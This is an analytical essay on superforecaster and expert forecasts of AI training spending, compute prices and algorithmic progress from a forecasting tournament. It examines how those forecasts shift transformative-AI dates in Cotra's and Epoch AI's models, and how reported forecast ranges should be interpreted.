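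The answers also allow a wider range of doubling times than FRI's, because FRI matched low answers for 2024 with low answers for 2050, and high answers with high ones. A forecaster could believe without contradiction that spending might start at $10 million in 2024 and still reach $1 billion by 2050, doubling about every four years, or that it might start at $70 million and shrink.

The median expert forecast for spending in 2024 was $60 million, less than twice the superforecasters' figure. The groups differed more about how spending could grow after that. Experts' inferred growth rates range from 5.7% to 19.5% a year, which would multiply spending by about 4 to 100 over 26 years. The superforecasters' rates would multiply it by 5 to 15. Hadshar writes that experts' forecasts were generally closer to Cotra's than superforecasters' were, by around an order of magnitude. A tenfold difference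 is much too large for the 2024 medians, but about right for the high end of spending in 2050.

#### Why the teams expected so little growth

The low forecasts mostly came from people who estimated what the largest projects currently cost and applied a modest multiplier. One team thought the cost of training had stayed at around $10 million for several years, since Google's language model PaLM cost about as much as DeepMind's older game-playing system AlphaZero. Another compared recent models with an influential 2018 OpenAI analysis, which found that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months. On that trend, the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but the team estimated that GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million.

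This is good evidence that the trend from 2018 had broken, but weak evidence for what the teams predicted instead. Doubling every one or two years would also have been a dramatic slowdown from doubling every 3.6 months, and would have led to much higher forecasts than doubling every 8.4 years. Hadshar notes that later analysis, with more data, put the historical doubling time at about six months.

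Several teams also expected a shortage of text for training language models. They cited the Chinchilla results, which implied that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would lack the data to train efficiently. One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be significantly larger than Chinchilla. Another was less sure that the shortage would last, because developers could turn to video and other kinds of data.

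The economic climate of 2022 also affected the forecasts. Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team thought money might become harder to raise. Some forecasters suspected that researchers had been building large models to show off, and that companies would soon decide the models weren't worth the money.

Other arguments were about what would count as a single experiment. Developers seemed to agree that a run shouldn't last more than a few months, which might limit spending on each one. They might also build AI out of many separately trained modules, or keep improving one long-lived model instead of training new ones. Total spending could then grow a great deal while the largest experiment stayed small. I think this is one of the better arguments for a low forecast of spending on the largest experiment, but it makes that forecast less useful for estimating when developers could afford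 TAI.

Several teams argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the demand for larger models. That argument holds only if developers want a roughly fixed amount of computing. If larger models are more valuable, cheaper compute gives developers a reason to buy much more of it, and spending can rise.

#### The case for high spending

Forecasters who gave high estimates started from how much someone might be able to pay, based on technology companies' budgets or megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project and the Large Hadron Collider. They assumed that AI spending would climb quickly towards that level. A government project, an international collaboration, or wealthy companies with strong reasons to compete could fund an experiment on that scale. Some also thought that AI might speed up the economy so much that ordinary limits on spending would no longer apply, which led one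 forecaster to give extremely high figures.

Teams differed on what counted as a high forecast. One team argued that spending would rise as AI created more value, but used this to support forecasts above its own median for 2024, which was only $25 million.

Cotra used the second approach. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025 and asked how much a company that had already spent that much would pay for a chance at TAI. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to over $100 billion in cash and market values close to $1 trillion. Borrowing 10% to 50% of that value would raise another $100 billion to $500 billion. She estimated that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run, and that spending on that run would reach about $100 billion by 2040, doubling about every two years from $1 billion in 2025. In the long run, she capped spending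 at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She compared this cap with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years.

Cotra and the superforecasters were partly answering different questions. Her $100 billion is what a company would pay if it had a good chance of building TAI, while FRI asked what developers would actually spend. Someone who thinks TAI is a century away should give FRI a low number, but could still agree with Cotra about what a company would pay if TAI were within reach. Cotra's model requires the conditional figure, so the XPT forecasts are probably too low to use in it, even if they correctly predict actual spending.

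#### The gap at the starting point

Cotra's spending forecast of $1 billion for 2025 is 29 times the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024. Her forecast required spending to double every six months, so the extra year explains a factor of four, and the forecasts still differ by a factor of about seven.

Secret projects might explain the rest. Cotra thought the largest unreleased training run was already 2 to 8 times the size of the largest published one. The XPT question also covered unreleased models, but participants didn't cite them as a reason for higher forecasts. Hadshar can't tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked the point or misunderstood the question.

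The participants also had less evidence than later forecasters. Hadshar notes that Epoch's spending inputs draw on research that was not yet available when forecasting closed in October 2022. The fall in technology shares that year made Cotra think a $1 billion training run by 2025 was a little less likely. By 2023, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was already too low.

The low starting point also makes the superforecasters' predicted growth look faster. If they had started from the experts' $60 million and still predicted $300 million for 2050, their doubling time would have been 11.2 years.

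### The price of computing

Question 47 was about the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of one GFLOPS on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. One GFLOPS is a speed of a billion FLOP per second. FRI converted the answers into FLOP per dollar, which also depends on how long a buyer runs the chip. A high price means few FLOP per dollar, so the expensive end of the forecasts comes first in this table:

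| Superforecasters | 95th-percentile price | Median price | 5th-percentile price |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2024 | 3.6e17 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 |
| Price halving time, 2024–2050 | 7.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Implied FLOP per dollar, 2050 | 4e18 | 6e19 | 1.5e21 |

In the median forecast, a dollar buys about 80 times as much compute in 2050 as in 2024. The low and high forecasts are 11 times and about 1,000 times as much, so the superforecasters were much less certain about chip prices than about spending.

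The median forecast was cautious by historical standards. One team cited a trend of tenfold improvement in performance per dollar every decade (the price halves every three years). At the group's median rate, the same improvement would take almost fourteen years.

#### Why the 2024 price was too high

Cotra's forecast for 2025 was 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, more than five times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Her original report had put it at 4e17, below the superforecasters' figure. She raised it in 2022 for three reasons. Nvidia's A100 chip gave 2 to 3 times as much performance per dollar as the V100 she had used, large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third. Together, these changes would raise the forecast by a factor of 6 to 13.5, which is consistent with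 her 9.5-fold increase.

FRI had asked for the retail price at a chip's release, so the superforecasters were right to ignore bulk discounts. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the difference. It can explain a factor of two or three of the fivefold difference, and the one-year difference in dates explains another factor of about 1.3 at Cotra's rate of improvement. Together they cover most of the gap, but part of it could still be a real error.

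One team reported in its rationale that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, which FRI had linked in the question's description. As a result, they predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. An editor later updated the article, but it still left out Nvidia's dedicated AI hardware, such as the H100. The team concluded that its forecast was faulty for every date and every percentile. Another team complained that it had few forecasters, limited arguments and erroneous inputs.

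This affects the halving time only if the 2024 and 2050 forecasts are wrong by different factors. If forecasters extrapolated from a bad starting price, both forecasts are wrong by the same factor and the halving time doesn't change. But if the right figure for 2024 was twice as many FLOP per dollar as forecast, and the 2050 forecast was sound, the halving time would be 4.9 years instead of 4.1.

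#### How far prices can fall

The teams that expected prices to fall quickly thought the recent slowdown might be temporary, and that progress could return to its older pace of a factor of ten every four or eight years. They thought Covid had raised the cost of hardware and electricity, but that this effect would wear off. They also thought optical computing, quantum computing, three-dimensional circuits or the use of advanced AI to design chips could cause a sudden drop in prices.

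Forecasters who expected prices to fall slowly cited physical limits and the slower progress since 2010. They argued that the easy improvements come first. They also argued that a war over Taiwan could disrupt supply, and that moving chip production to the United States could take decades. Manufacturers might also improve memory instead of pursuing more FLOP, as Apple had done with its recent laptop chips. Computers would then get better without getting much cheaper by FRI's measure.

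One team considered global catastrophes, some of which might force people back to mechanical computers or pen and paper. Its members put the probability of such events at about 5%, so they reasoned that only their 95th-percentile prices should reflect them. This is sensible, but it means the highest prices in the range partly reflect worlds where nobody is training large models.

Cotra expected prices to halve every 2.5 years, in part because she included improvements that FRI's question left out. Keeping data closer to the processor could cut costs by a factor of about three, and calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could cut them by another factor of two. If all of this sixfold gain arrives between 2024 and 2050, removing it lengthens her halving time for those years to 3.3 years. Measured by the number of halvings, this closes about two thirds of the gap between her forecast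 and the superforecasters' halving time of 4.1 years. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from disagreement about whether a new technology will take over when silicon chips stop improving.

It isn't clear that Cotra's hardware forecasts deserve more trust than the superforecasters'. She said hers were the estimates in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's technical forecasts.

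### Training efficiency on ImageNet

In question 48, FRI used image classification to measure algorithmic progress. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and AlexNet is the 2012 program that made neural networks the leading method for classifying them. Participants predicted how much less compute developers would need by the end of 2024 and 2030 to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet.

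The groups started from measurements by Hernandez and Brown, two researchers at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt six leading image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it was as accurate as AlexNet, and counted the FLOP used. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months.

One team extrapolated this trend and got a factor of 382 for 2024 and 9,768 for 2030, so efficiency would improve about 26-fold between those years. The superforecasters' median halving time of 1.6 years gives a 13-fold improvement. The outer figures are lopsided:

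| Source of the growth rate | Orders of magnitude a year | Improvement, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.09–0.20 | 3.5-fold to 16-fold |
| Experts, 5th to 95th percentile | 0.15–0.23 | 8-fold to 24-fold |
| Trend from 2012 to 2019 | 0.23 | 26-fold |

Even the high rates don't exceed the historical trend, but the participants didn't necessarily rule out faster progress. FRI calculated the high rates from the 95th-percentile answers for both 2024 and 2030. If a forecaster allowed for a very large improvement by 2024, there was less left to add by 2030, so the calculated rate between those years was lower.

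The forecasters who expected a slowdown argued that a 44-fold gain in seven years would be hard to repeat. They said that training a good image classifier must take some minimum amount of compute, and that researchers might care more about accuracy than efficiency, or concentrate on very large models. One team thought a move towards AI that explains its decisions would use extra compute.

Others expected progress to continue because the technology was young and efficiency would matter more as developers ran into limits on compute. One team found a public list of image classifiers that included several recent models needing far fewer operations to run than EfficientNet. If such models also take less compute to train, large gains had already happened that were missing from the reference data. Another team wrote that "No one seems to know" and that stagnation seemed as plausible as exponential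 growth.

Some of the low forecasts were based on how FRI would measure progress. OpenAI had set up a page where researchers could submit more efficient models, but nobody had submitted any. The reference table had few entries, and its maintainers rarely updated it. A forecaster could reasonably expect the recorded figure to stay at 44 while algorithms kept improving. The low end of the superforecasters' range is therefore weaker evidence about algorithmic progress than it appears.

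ImageNet is also a narrow test. Cotra expected the compute requirement for TAI to halve every 2 to 3.5 years, which is slower than the superforecasters' median. She had looked at the same results but assumed that progress would be faster on a well-defined task, which many researchers can optimise directly, than on a system nobody has built yet. Image classification, language and motor control might all have to improve before TAI took less compute to train.

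To make the forecasts more comparable, Hadshar estimates how much Cotra slowed down the historical rate. If Cotra lengthened her shortest starting halving time from 14 months to 24, she slowed the rate by a factor of 1.7. Applying that factor to the superforecasters' 1.6 years gives 2.7 years, in the middle of Cotra's range. This adjustment removes most of the apparent disagreement about algorithms, although the factor is a guess, and Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of her model.

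At the superforecasters' medians, effective compute would grow by about 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, with about 0.04 coming from higher spending, 0.07 from cheaper computing and 0.19 from better algorithms. Algorithms would therefore account for almost two thirds of the growth, but theirs is the only one of the three forecasts that stops at 2030 and covers only image classifiers. Hadshar's adjustment lowers the contribution from algorithms to 0.11 and the total to about 0.22.

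### Did discussion make the experts too cautious?

The experts initially forecast much higher spending in 2030 than the superforecasters did. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts considerably, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. This surprised some readers, who thought even the experts' original forecasts were too low.

One reader saw evidence of groupthink among superforecasters. He had the impression from talking with some of them that they deferred to each other a lot. This would be understandable, because superforecasters usually perform well, and someone who takes part in many tournaments could learn that agreeing with them helps. Experts in the same tournament might have picked up the same habit.

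However, this explanation doesn't fit the changes very well. If superforecasters had mainly deferred to each other, their median should have stayed where it was, but it moved towards the experts. The teams also didn't reach a consensus. One rationale describes a split between members who applied a modest multiplier to current costs and members who followed Cotra in predicting rapid growth.

Discussion also had little effect in most of the tournament. Karger and colleagues report that after four months of debate about existential threats, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. According to FRI's announcement, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although money was offered for persuading others. If participants generally tended to conform, they should have done so on those questions too. The large revision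 on spending looks more like an exception, perhaps caused by something particular to that question.

One likely reason experts lowered their forecasts is that the low forecasts came with concrete numbers. An expert with only a vague sense that spending was growing very fast would have met teammates who could point to GPT-3's cost, the apparent plateau at $10 million and the budget cuts at Meta and Google. Lowering the forecast was a reasonable response to that evidence, even though much of it was stale or misleading. On chip prices, for example, five people made similar mistakes because they had used the same Wikipedia article, without needing to defer to each other.

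The expert sample was also small enough that a few people could have moved its median a long way. Separating these explanations would require following individual experts through the four stages and comparing what they wrote when they changed their forecasts. Whichever explanation is right, the forecasts were not independent. The 31 superforecasters worked from much the same facts and read each other's arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the answer alone.

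## How far do the groups' forecasts move a model's date for transformative AI?

Superforecasters' predictions move the median date for TAI from about 2050 to the 2080s in Cotra's model, and from 2036 to 2065 in Epoch AI's. Experts' predictions move Epoch AI's date to 2052. FRI kept each model's compute requirement and replaced only the growth inputs it had forecasts for, so the new dates don't reflect the forecasters' own views on how much compute TAI needs.

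### Cotra's model with the tournament's inputs

Together, the superforecasters' medians for 2024 imply a largest run of

$35 million × 7e17 FLOP per dollar ≈ 2.5e25 FLOP

At the doubling times FRI inferred, the 2050 budget is about $300 million and a dollar buys 5.7e19 FLOP. The largest run therefore reaches about 1.7e28 FLOP, a 700-fold increase in 26 years.

Better algorithms add to this by lowering the requirement, but Cotra's model caps the reduction at two orders of magnitude (OOM) under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, three under the genome and medium-horizon hypotheses, four under long horizons and five under evolution. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, the 2050 run is therefore equivalent to at most 1.7e31 FLOP with the original algorithms. The median requirement under that hypothesis is 3e34 FLOP, almost 2,000 times as much. There is still some chance that the run would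 be enough, because each hypothesis covers a wide range of requirements.

With Cotra's original inputs, the largest run in 2050 uses about 2e32 FLOP, some 12,000 times as much as the superforecasters' figure. Her budget starts at $1 billion in 2025 and grows until it reaches 1% of US GDP, which is roughly $500 billion in 2050, when a dollar buys 4e20 FLOP.

The table below shows the probabilities Hadshar reports from the model that someone can afford the compute TAI needs. The compute column is calculated from the inputs. The "most aggressive" run combines the group's low forecasts for chip prices with its high forecasts for spending and efficiency, and the "most conservative" run does the opposite.

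| Inputs | Largest affordable run in 2050 (FLOP) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2e32 | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 1.6e30 | 6% | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | 1.7e28 | 3% | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 2e26 | 1% | 7% | 31% |

Even the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs give a lower probability of transformative AI than Cotra's inputs do in every year. Their most conservative inputs give a probability below 50% that it arrives this century.

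Cutting the compute of the largest affordable training run by a factor of 12,000 takes only 26 percentage points off the probability of transformative AI by 2050, or about six points for each factor of ten. The effect is small because Cotra's distribution over the compute required is wide, so no single order of magnitude holds much of the probability.

It also helps to explain why Hadshar got mostly similar results for experts and superforecasters, even though the experts' forecasts were closer to Cotra's. The results differed most for the two groups' most aggressive inputs, which give a probability of transformative AI by 2050 of about 51% for the experts and 32% for the superforecasters. The experts' most aggressive inputs were the only ones from the tournament that gave a higher probability than Cotra's own.

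FRI published two median dates for transformative AI using the superforecasters' inputs. Hadshar gives about 2090 in the write-up of this exercise and about 2080 in the overview of the tournament's AI timelines. The model's probability of transformative AI is about 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. A straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088, and a curve that flattens with time would cross it a few years earlier, so the two dates may be different roundings of one result. The most aggressive inputs give a median of about 2065, and the most conservative give one after 2100.

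The later dates also depend heavily on extrapolation, because the model runs to 2100 and none of FRI's compute questions went past 2050. The 8.4-year doubling time for spending does not show a slowdown after 2030. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar's personal assessment of the forecasts, gives the superforecasters' median for 2030 as $100 million, which implies a doubling time of about 12.6 years from 2030 to 2050. If spending kept growing at that slower rate after 2050, the 2100 budget would be about a quarter of the one in FRI's calculation, and the 60% would fall by perhaps four or five percentage points.

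### The inputs behind the difference

Hadshar attributes most of the difference in output to two inputs, the growth of spending and the fall in chip prices, with spending growth the larger. The sizes are easy to check for 2050:

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters' median | Effect on affordable compute in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | Doubles every 2.5 years, up to 1% of GDP | Doubles every 8.4 years | −1.8 OOM |
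| Spending at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | −1.5 OOM |
| Fall in chip prices | Halve every 2.5 years | Halve every 4.1 years | −1.1 OOM |
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4e17 | 7e17 | +0.2 OOM |

The two spending rows account for more than three quarters of the net difference. The starting budget matters relatively less by 2100, because the growth rates have had much longer to compound.

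The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but this hardly changes the model's results because the model caps how much algorithms can improve. If the compute requirement halves every 1.6 years, the medium-horizon hypothesis reaches its cap of three orders of magnitude in 16 years. With Hadshar's adjusted halving time of 2.7 years, the same improvement takes 27 years, so it is still almost complete by 2050.

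Hadshar's own choice of inputs shows how much of the disagreement comes from this one term. She used the superforecasters' most aggressive rate for chip prices, which is close to Cotra's, and a faster rate of algorithmic progress than Cotra's. For spending, she largely disregarded the tournament forecasts and assumed $650 million in 2025, doubling every three years. With these inputs, the model gives about 53% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's result. Hadshar did not treat this as her own forecast for TAI because she had not formed a view on the compute requirement.

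### Epoch AI's model with the tournament's inputs

In the second exercise, from August 2023, FRI replaced the cost of the largest current training run, the yearly growth in that cost and the rate of algorithmic progress, but not chip prices. The hardware term that users can adjust in Epoch AI's model covers only the extra gain from specialised chips, whereas the tournament had asked about the price of computing as a whole.

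The growth rows below convert the yearly rates in Hadshar's comparison into ten-year multiples, before any ceiling applies.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run at the start | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Growth in spending over ten years | 19-fold to 660-fold | 1.7-fold to 6-fold | 1.9-fold to 2.8-fold |
| Algorithmic gain over ten years | 130-fold to 3 million-fold | 30-fold to 200-fold | 8-fold to 100-fold |
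| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

Compared with Epoch AI's defaults, which extrapolate historical trends, the experts' inputs delay the model's median date by 16 years and the superforecasters' by 29. The two groups' medians are 13 years apart, closer to each other than either is to the default median.

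The groups' forecasts change the model's date for TAI much more than its probability of TAI by 2100. With Epoch AI's inputs, the probability is 70% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. By 2050 budgets and algorithms are close to their limits, and most of the remaining probability is on requirements too large to meet at any growth rate the model allows, so slower growth mainly delays TAI and makes it only somewhat less likely this century.

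Hadshar again found that growth in spending had the largest effect, this time closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting budget hardly mattered, because $35 million and $60 million differ by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude. Effective compute grows by that much in less than half a year at Epoch AI's default rates and in about a year at the superforecasters' rates. The starting budget mattered a good deal in Cotra's model because the budgets there differed by a factor of 29.

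Epoch AI's model draws its values at random, so the published results are averages of five runs. Three of about 50 runs gave median dates after 2100, many decades later than the others. FRI excluded these three as a probable glitch after consulting Epoch AI.

The write-up's caveats give the model's probabilities for 2070 as 35% with superforecaster inputs and 46% with expert inputs, but its results table gives 53% and 65%. The figures in the caveats were probably left over from the exercise with Cotra's model, where the corresponding superforecaster result is 35%. FRI also repeated the calculation using only forecasters who had answered its later survey and got about 54% and 64%, which supports the table.

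Epoch AI's default range for algorithmic progress also appears in two versions, 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year and 0.35 to 0.75. Hadshar writes that neither group's range overlaps with the default. This is true of the second version, but the experts' range of 0.15 to 0.23 overlaps slightly with the first.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of group. With superforecaster inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 and Epoch AI's gives 53%, and their median dates are about twenty years apart. The results differ partly because the compute requirements differ, and partly because FRI used the superforecasters' cautious chip price forecasts only in Cotra's model.

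### When the requirement is lower

A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objected that the exercise leaves out the most important input, the distribution of compute requirements. When he used a distribution he considered reasonable and kept Cotra's other inputs, he got a median of about 2030. A distribution more extreme than Cotra's could make the date arbitrarily late.

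Hadshar agreed that the requirement matters more. She added that the growth inputs might make a negligible difference for someone with the commenter's view, but that they move the median by about forty years for someone who accepts Cotra's distribution.

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows why both can be right. Suppose the requirement is a single known number, and better algorithms can lower it by at most three orders of magnitude. They halve it every three years with Cotra's inputs and every 1.6 years with the superforecasters'. The table gives the year in which someone could first afford TAI:

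| Requirement in 2025 (FLOP) | Cotra's 2020 inputs | Superforecasters' medians |
|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 1e32 | 2041 | 2058 |
| 1e34 | 2047 | 2076 |
| 3e35 (Cotra's median) | 2053 | 2090 |

If the requirement is low, developers are already close to it, so slow growth causes little delay. The faster algorithmic progress that superforecasters predict also makes up for some of the low spending they predict, at first. Once those algorithmic gains run out, effective compute in their forecast grows by only about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, so each further factor of ten in the requirement adds about nine years.

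A second commenter replied that adopting the tournament's figures would still noticeably delay the first commenter's forecast. In this simplified model, it would move a date of 2030 to about 2035. That delay is small compared with Cotra's uncertainty, but not small for someone who expected TAI in seven years.

The second commenter also thought that the tournament's forecasters would probably predict higher spending if they accepted such a low requirement. This problem affects both exercises, because the tournament's spending forecasts don't assume that TAI is within reach. FRI combines them with a distribution in which TAI might need only 1e28 FLOP, in which case investors would presumably behave quite differently. The resulting dates are probably later than the same forecasters would give if they accepted the model's requirement.

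### What the forecasters answered when FRI asked them directly

FRI's exit survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Unlike the tournament, it offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no discussion. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Question | Superforecasters (78) | All experts (58 or 59) | AI domain experts (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070, defined by GDP | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
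| The same GDP growth by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The superforecasters' own forecast of 3.75% is far below the 35% and 53% that the two models give with the superforecasters' inputs. The experts' 16% is also far below the 65% from Epoch AI's model.

Most of this gap probably exists because the forecasters don't believe the models, as their comments in the tournament suggest. They might think TAI needs more compute, but it would have to be far more. The superforecasters' median inputs make a training run of about 2e30 FLOP affordable in 2070. Cotra's model still gives 7% in FRI's most conservative run of it, where only 2e26 FLOP is affordable by 2050. To get below 7% for 2070 by changing only the compute requirement, a superforecaster would have to set it at least 10,000 times higher than Cotra did. That is possible, given how uncertain the requirement is, but it is more likely that many of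 them doubted that affordable compute would lead to TAI at all, or that the economy would respond so quickly.

Different definitions explain another part of the gap, because the survey's TAI question required a jump in world GDP and neither model does. But the GDP threshold can't be the main reason, because answers to the AGI question, which had no such condition, are still well below the models' results.

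Forecasts seem to depend on a question's wording even when the subject is nearly the same. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about 75% by 2100. The 2050 figure is almost the same as the 20% for that year from Cotra's model, and higher than the 13% the superforecasters gave in the survey for AGI by 2070. Bostrom might use a looser definition than FRI did, but Hadshar notes that direct questions about AGI and TAI generally produced later dates than indirect ones.

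The two sides of the comparison also include different people. FRI checked that the model's results stay the same if it uses only the compute forecasts of superforecasters who later answered the survey. But at most 31 of the survey's 78 superforecasters had made those forecasts, so at least 47 contributed to the survey's 3.75% but not to the model's 35%. The mismatch is even larger among the experts. FRI could have removed this difference for the superforecasters by comparing the model's output with the survey answers of only those who had made compute forecasts.

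Some of the answers also contradict each other. In all three groups, the median probability of the GDP jump happening by 2100 is lower than the median for 2070. Both questions had the same number of respondents. If they were the same people, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because the median for 2100 would have been at least as high as the median for 2070 if everyone had given 2100 at least as high a probability. One possible reason is that the 2070 question used the label "transformative AI", which may have led people to think about AI's importance instead of the GDP threshold.

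The groups' answers about AGI are similarly inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the figures are 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these gaps, although some people may have used "agree" to mean only that AGI was a serious possibility.

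For the superforecasters, these contradictions are too small to explain the gap between the survey and the models. Their answers on growth by 2100 were consistently sceptical, at 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The experts' answers varied much more, from 19% in the tournament to 10% in the survey. Among AI domain experts, the median was 25% for the five tournament forecasters who later took the survey, and 5% for all 23 who answered the survey's version of the question.

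## What does a reported range of forecasts mean?

FRI's published ranges show how uncertain a typical forecaster was, but not how much the forecasters disagreed. The superforecasters' range for spending in 2024, $10 million to $70 million, runs from the median of their 5th-percentile answers to the median of their 95th. If everyone in the upper half of the group had expected billions, neither figure would have changed.

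Four different things can appear in a chart or table as the range of a group's forecasts:

- One person's interval runs from that person's 5th percentile to their 95th.
- The median-percentile interval, which FRI reports, runs from the group's median 5th-percentile answer to its median 95th-percentile answer.
- The between-forecaster spread is how far apart different people's central estimates lie.
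- The sampling error of the group median is how much the median would probably change if FRI had recruited a different set of similar people.

### Five forecasters and their ranges

Suppose five people forecast the cost of the largest training run in some future year. Three of them give $1 billion and $10 billion as their 5th and 95th percentiles. The other two give $100 billion and $1 trillion. If each person's distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about $3.2 billion for each of the first three and $316 billion for each of the other two.

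| Range | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Own interval, three people | 1 to 10 |
| Own interval, two people | 100 to 1,000 |
| Median-percentile interval | 1 to 10 |
| Between-forecaster spread, lowest to highest median | 3.2 to 316 |
| 90% confidence interval for the group median | 3.2 to 316 |
| Pooled distribution, 5th to 95th percentile | 1.2 to 710 |

The five 5th-percentile answers, in billions of dollars, are 1, 1, 1, 100 and 100, so the middle one is 1. The middle 95th-percentile answer is 10. The two people who expect a cost a hundred times higher have no effect on the result, but if one of the other three gave the same answers as them, the interval would become $100 billion to $1 trillion.

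The pooled distribution averages the five people's probabilities. Its lowest 5% comes entirely from the three low forecasters, who make up 60% of the group, so it ends at $1.2 billion, the amount below which each of them puts 8.3% (0.05/0.6) of their own probability. Its highest 5% comes from the two high forecasters and starts at about $710 billion, the amount above which each of them puts 12.5% of their own probability. If one person moved from the low group to the high group, the pooled range would only move to between $1.4 billion and $830 billion.

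Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, give the general formula for the variance of a pooled distribution:

pooled variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

In this example, the first term is 0.09 squared orders of magnitude and the second, which measures disagreement, is 0.96. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 90% of the group's uncertainty, and the median-percentile interval leaves all of it out.

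Even the pooled range doesn't show that the group has split into two camps. The group gives only a 5% chance to costs between $10 billion and $100 billion, which is the middle of the range. A reader would need the individual medians or the whole curve to see the split.

### FRI's "confidence interval"

Hadshar treats FRI's most aggressive and most conservative figures as a 90% confidence interval for the group's median. This is wrong if the term has its usual statistical meaning, because FRI's interval describes how uncertain a typical member of the group is, not the sampling error of the median.

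The bootstrap is a common way to estimate sampling error. An analyst draws a new group of the same size at random from the original forecasters, allowing repeats, and records its median. After thousands of draws, the middle 90% of the recorded medians form the confidence interval. In the example, 32% of the draws contain at least three high forecasters and have a median of $316 billion instead of $3.2 billion, so the confidence interval includes both values.

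Sampling error shrinks as the group grows, so the confidence interval narrows, but the other ranges don't. With 300 low forecasters and 200 high ones, almost every draw would have a median of $3.2 billion, so the confidence interval would be extremely narrow. The two camps would still disagree by a factor of a hundred, and the median-percentile interval would still be $1 billion to $10 billion.

Suppose the 31 superforecasters' central estimates for the 2024 spending forecast had a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The 90% confidence interval for their $35 million median would then be about $23 million to $54 million. With four times as many forecasters, that interval would narrow to about $28 million to $43 million, while FRI's range of $10 million to $70 million would stay roughly the same.

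The Forecasting Research Institute does use real confidence intervals in its analysis of the tournament's accuracy, where the error bars around each group's median estimate of long-term risks are 95% bootstrap intervals. A narrow bar means that similar participants would probably have produced a similar median, not that the participants felt sure of their answers.

In the comparison with Epoch AI's model, Hadshar defines the tournament's interval more carefully, as the range between the two median percentiles, and warns that it is not directly comparable to Epoch AI's. One difference that is easy to correct is that Epoch AI gives 80% intervals while the tournament's are nominally 90%, which makes Epoch AI's look too narrow in comparison. If Epoch AI's uncertainty about algorithmic progress follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 80% interval in Hadshar's input table, 0.21 to 0.65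 orders of magnitude a year, becomes a 90% interval of about 0.18 to 0.76. The 90% interval overlaps slightly with the superforecasters' 0.09 to 0.20, although the 80% interval did not. The same correction for spending growth gives about 30% to 105% a year, still well above both groups' ranges.

A median-percentile interval may also be one that nobody in the group gave. If three people give 5th-to-95th percentile intervals of 1 to 5, 2 to 1,000 and 10 to 20, the median 5th percentile is 2 and the median 95th percentile is 20. The interval from 2 to 20 covers a factor of 10, while the three people's own intervals cover factors of 5, 500 and 2. To compare how confident two groups are, it would be better to calculate the width of each person's interval first and then take the median.

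### Uncertainty about growth

FRI calculated its growth rates by pairing low answers for 2024 with low answers for 2050, and high answers with high answers. This assumes that spending at the low end in 2024 will also be at the low end in 2050.

In orders of magnitude, growth is the difference between the two levels, and its variance is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations for the two years and ρ is the correlation between them. FRI's matching amounts to setting ρ to 1, which gives the smallest possible variance. The superforecasters' ranges for spending show how much this matters:

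| Correlation between 2024 and 2050 | Growth in spending over 26 years (90% range) |
|---|---|
| 1 (FRI's matching) | 5-fold to 14-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold to 32-fold |
| 0 | 1.4-fold to 50-fold |

The true correlation is probably positive, because a forecaster who underestimates current spending will tend to underestimate later spending too. But many events unrelated to the 2024 budget could affect spending over the following 26 years, so the correlation is unlikely to be close to 1.

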